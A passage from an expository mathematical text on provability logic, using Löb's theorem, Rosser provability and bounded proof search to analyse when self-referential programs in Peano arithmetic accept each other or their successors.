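3. Let Y⁺ be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts the same programs as Y. Program 5 accepts Y⁺. For one step, PA proves that Y⁺ is safe because it likes chocolate. For two or more steps, PA can derive Con from the safety of Program 5, as in line 1, and then use line 2.
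4. No successor of Y can lose in n − 1 or fewer steps. By line 3, Y⁺ can't lose in n or fewer steps, and it has the same successors as Y.
5. Y says yes to chocolate. Let Z be a program that accepts nobody and says yes to chocolate if PA is inconsistent or Y says yes. By line 2, PA proves that Z says yes, so Program 5 accepts Z. Since Program 5 can't lose in two steps, Z does say yes. By line 1, the reason must be that Y says yes.

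Lines 4 and 5 show that Y can't lose in n or fewer steps. This holds for every Y that Program 5⁺ accepts, so 5⁺ can't lose in n + 1 or fewer steps. It can't lose in one step either, because it likes chocolate. PA can carry out the whole argument, so it proves □K → K, and by Löb's theorem it proves K. Program 5 therefore accepts Program 5⁺.

The converse is easier. If PA proves that Program 5 can't lose in fewer steps than 5⁺, then 5⁺ accepts everything that Program 5 accepts, so Program 5 really can't lose in fewer steps. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that Program 5 can't lose in fewer steps, so 5⁺ accepts Program 5.

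The choice between PA and PA+1 therefore matters for Payor's bot but doesn't prevent the two versions of Program 5 from accepting each other. In its test, Program 5 can assume that it hasn't lost yet, which already implies that PA is consistent.

### Unusual notions of proof

So far, □ has satisfied the rules of checking, chaining and internal checking. But a formula can pick out exactly the provable sentences and still violate these rules. In 2014, the logicians Halbach and Visser described how the properties of self-referential sentences can depend on three choices: the coding of sentences as numbers, the formula that expresses a property such as provability, and the method for finding the fixed point.

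Georg Kreisel gave an early example in reply to Henkin's question. Grabmayr and colleagues present a simpler version, due to Henkin himself. It starts from a term t that names the following sentence, which we call T:

T: t ≠ t, and the sentence named t is provable.

PA refutes T, because t = t. We can define a new notion of provability, □\*, by the formula "x ≠ t, and x is provable". If PA is consistent, □\* is true of exactly the provable sentences, since it excludes only T, which isn't provable. Substituting t for x in this formula gives T, so T states its own provability in the sense of □\*, and PA refutes it.

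If we apply the usual diagonal method to □\* instead, we get another sentence that states its own provability, and PA proves this one. Two solutions of Henkin's equation for □\* can therefore have opposite truth values.

This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because □\* breaks the chaining rule. PA proves ⊥ → T, since a contradiction implies everything, and it also proves ¬□\*T. If □\* obeyed the chaining rule, PA would therefore prove ¬□\*⊥, which is equivalent to Con.

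Grabmayr and colleagues call T an accidental case of self-reference. They propose conditions on the coding and the diagonal method that exclude such cases but keep the sentences that systematic methods produce. They also point out that provable equivalence is a coarse standard, since it doesn't distinguish between any two theorems of PA. This coarseness doesn't matter for deciding whom a bot accepts, as long as □ obeys the usual rules.

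J. Barkley Rosser introduced another notion of provability in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A sentence P is Rosser-provable, written □ᴿP, if it has a proof and no proof of ¬P comes earlier in the list of all proofs. If PA is consistent, P is Rosser-provable exactly when it is provable.

Rosser provability looks attractive for an agent that must trust its own reasoning, because PA proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1). There is a known proof of 0 ≠ 1, so a proof of 0 = 1 would count only if it came earlier, and PA can check that none of the finitely many earlier proofs proves 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem doesn't forbid this, since Rosser provability doesn't meet some of the conditions the theorem relies on. According to *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), no version of Rosser provability satisfies both chaining and internal checking.

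If a FairBot cooperates exactly when its opponent's cooperation is Rosser-provable, then its move against its own copy satisfies A ↔ □ᴿA. With ordinary provability, this equation would guarantee cooperation. But PA proves both □ᴿ(0 = 0) and ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1), so 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 are both solutions, and the equation alone doesn't determine whether FairBot cooperates.

There may also be solutions that PA can neither prove nor refute. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) reports that some standard ways of defining proofs allow such solutions and others don't.

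Rosser's sentence raises the same question. Solovay (2003), in *Rosser sentences*, describes it as provably equivalent to the claim that any proof of the sentence comes after some proof of its negation. Guaspari and Solovay showed in 1979 that all such sentences are provably equivalent to each other for some definitions of proof but not for others.

Blanck explains how to construct definitions of both kinds. A modified list of proofs follows the usual order and keeps a record of Rosser sentences. If a proof of one of these sentences or its negation ever turns up, PA is inconsistent, and all sentences are provable. The modified list can then arrange the remaining proofs as it likes:

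- In one version, the order of proofs is the same for every recorded sentence. For example, each sentence may come before its negation. All Rosser sentences then have the same truth value.
- In the other version, some sentences come before their negations and others come after them. Two Rosser sentences can then have different truth values.

If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, so the rearrangement never happens. But PA can't prove that it never happens, so the choice of arrangement affects which equivalences PA can prove. Similarly, two definitions of proof may agree on every actual proof but differ on which agents are provably equivalent.

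The question remains difficult for the definitions of proof that logicians normally use. Solovay didn't know the answer for the precise definitions in the well-known logic textbooks by Stephen Kleene and Joseph Shoenfield, or even whether it is the same for both. Aguilera (2021), in *881*, still considered the problem open for the usual definition of proof.

In a related problem, Kurahashi and Visser (2025), in *Extensional Independence*, prove that some dependence on wording is unavoidable. Joel Hamkins had asked for a formula ρ that gives, for each sentence φ consistent with PA, a sentence ρ(φ) that PA+φ neither proves nor refutes. Whenever two sentences are provably equivalent, ρ should also give provably equivalent results. No such formula exists:

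1. By the diagonal lemma, there are sentences φ₀ and φ₁ for which PA proves φ₀ ↔ ρ(φ₀) and φ₁ ↔ ¬ρ(φ₁).
2. PA+φ₀ proves ρ(φ₀), which it should leave undecided if it is consistent. So it is inconsistent, and PA refutes φ₀ and therefore also ρ(φ₀).
3. In the same way, PA+φ₁ refutes ρ(φ₁), so it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes φ₁ and proves ρ(φ₁).
4. PA refutes both φ₀ and φ₁, so they are provably equivalent. But PA refutes ρ(φ₀) and proves ρ(φ₁), so the results are not.

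The proof depends on sentences that PA refutes. Kurahashi and Visser show that a suitable formula does exist if the results have to be equivalent only for sentences consistent with PA.

### Searches of limited length

A bot that runs on an ordinary computer can look only at proofs up to some length. Suppose we replace □ with □ₖ, which allows proofs of at most k characters, in both the definition of good and the bot's acceptance rule. The bot still accepts its own copy if k is large enough to allow the short proof that the copy is good.

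Two bots based on different solutions G and H may now reject each other. Suppose the shortest proof of H(Y) has exactly k characters. To turn it into a proof of G(Y), we have to add some steps, so the shortest proof of G(Y) may be slightly longer than k characters. The H bot then accepts Y, but □ₖG(Y) is false, so the H bot isn't good in the sense of G. If PA is sound, the G bot rejects the H bot. One such candidate is enough to make the two bots behave like two versions of Program 2.

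We can avoid this by limiting only the bot's own search. The definition of good keeps the ordinary □, and the bot accepts Y if □ₖgood(Y). The bot is then good because any proof of at most k characters also counts as a proof under □. The earlier argument also works in PA for a variant that uses H. Whenever the variant accepts a program Y, there is a proof of H(Y), and therefore a proof of G(Y) of some length, so PA proves that the variant is good in the sense of G.

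This also works if the variant searches through longer proofs than the original bot. A bot with a small search limit can therefore accept a successor with a larger one, as long as the proof about the successor fits within the smaller limit. If PA is sound, the chain remains safe because every accepted program really is good.

The proof about a variant may still be too long, because it has to show that the variant's formula satisfies Payor's equation, which can be difficult if the code is convoluted. No method of calculating a limit on proof length from the length of the variant's code can work for all equations. Grabmayr and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide which sentences provably satisfy a given self-referential equation. If we could compute how long the proof might have to be, we could decide this by searching all proofs up to that length. So for any computable limit,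 there are sentences that provably satisfy the equation but whose proofs are all longer than the limit.
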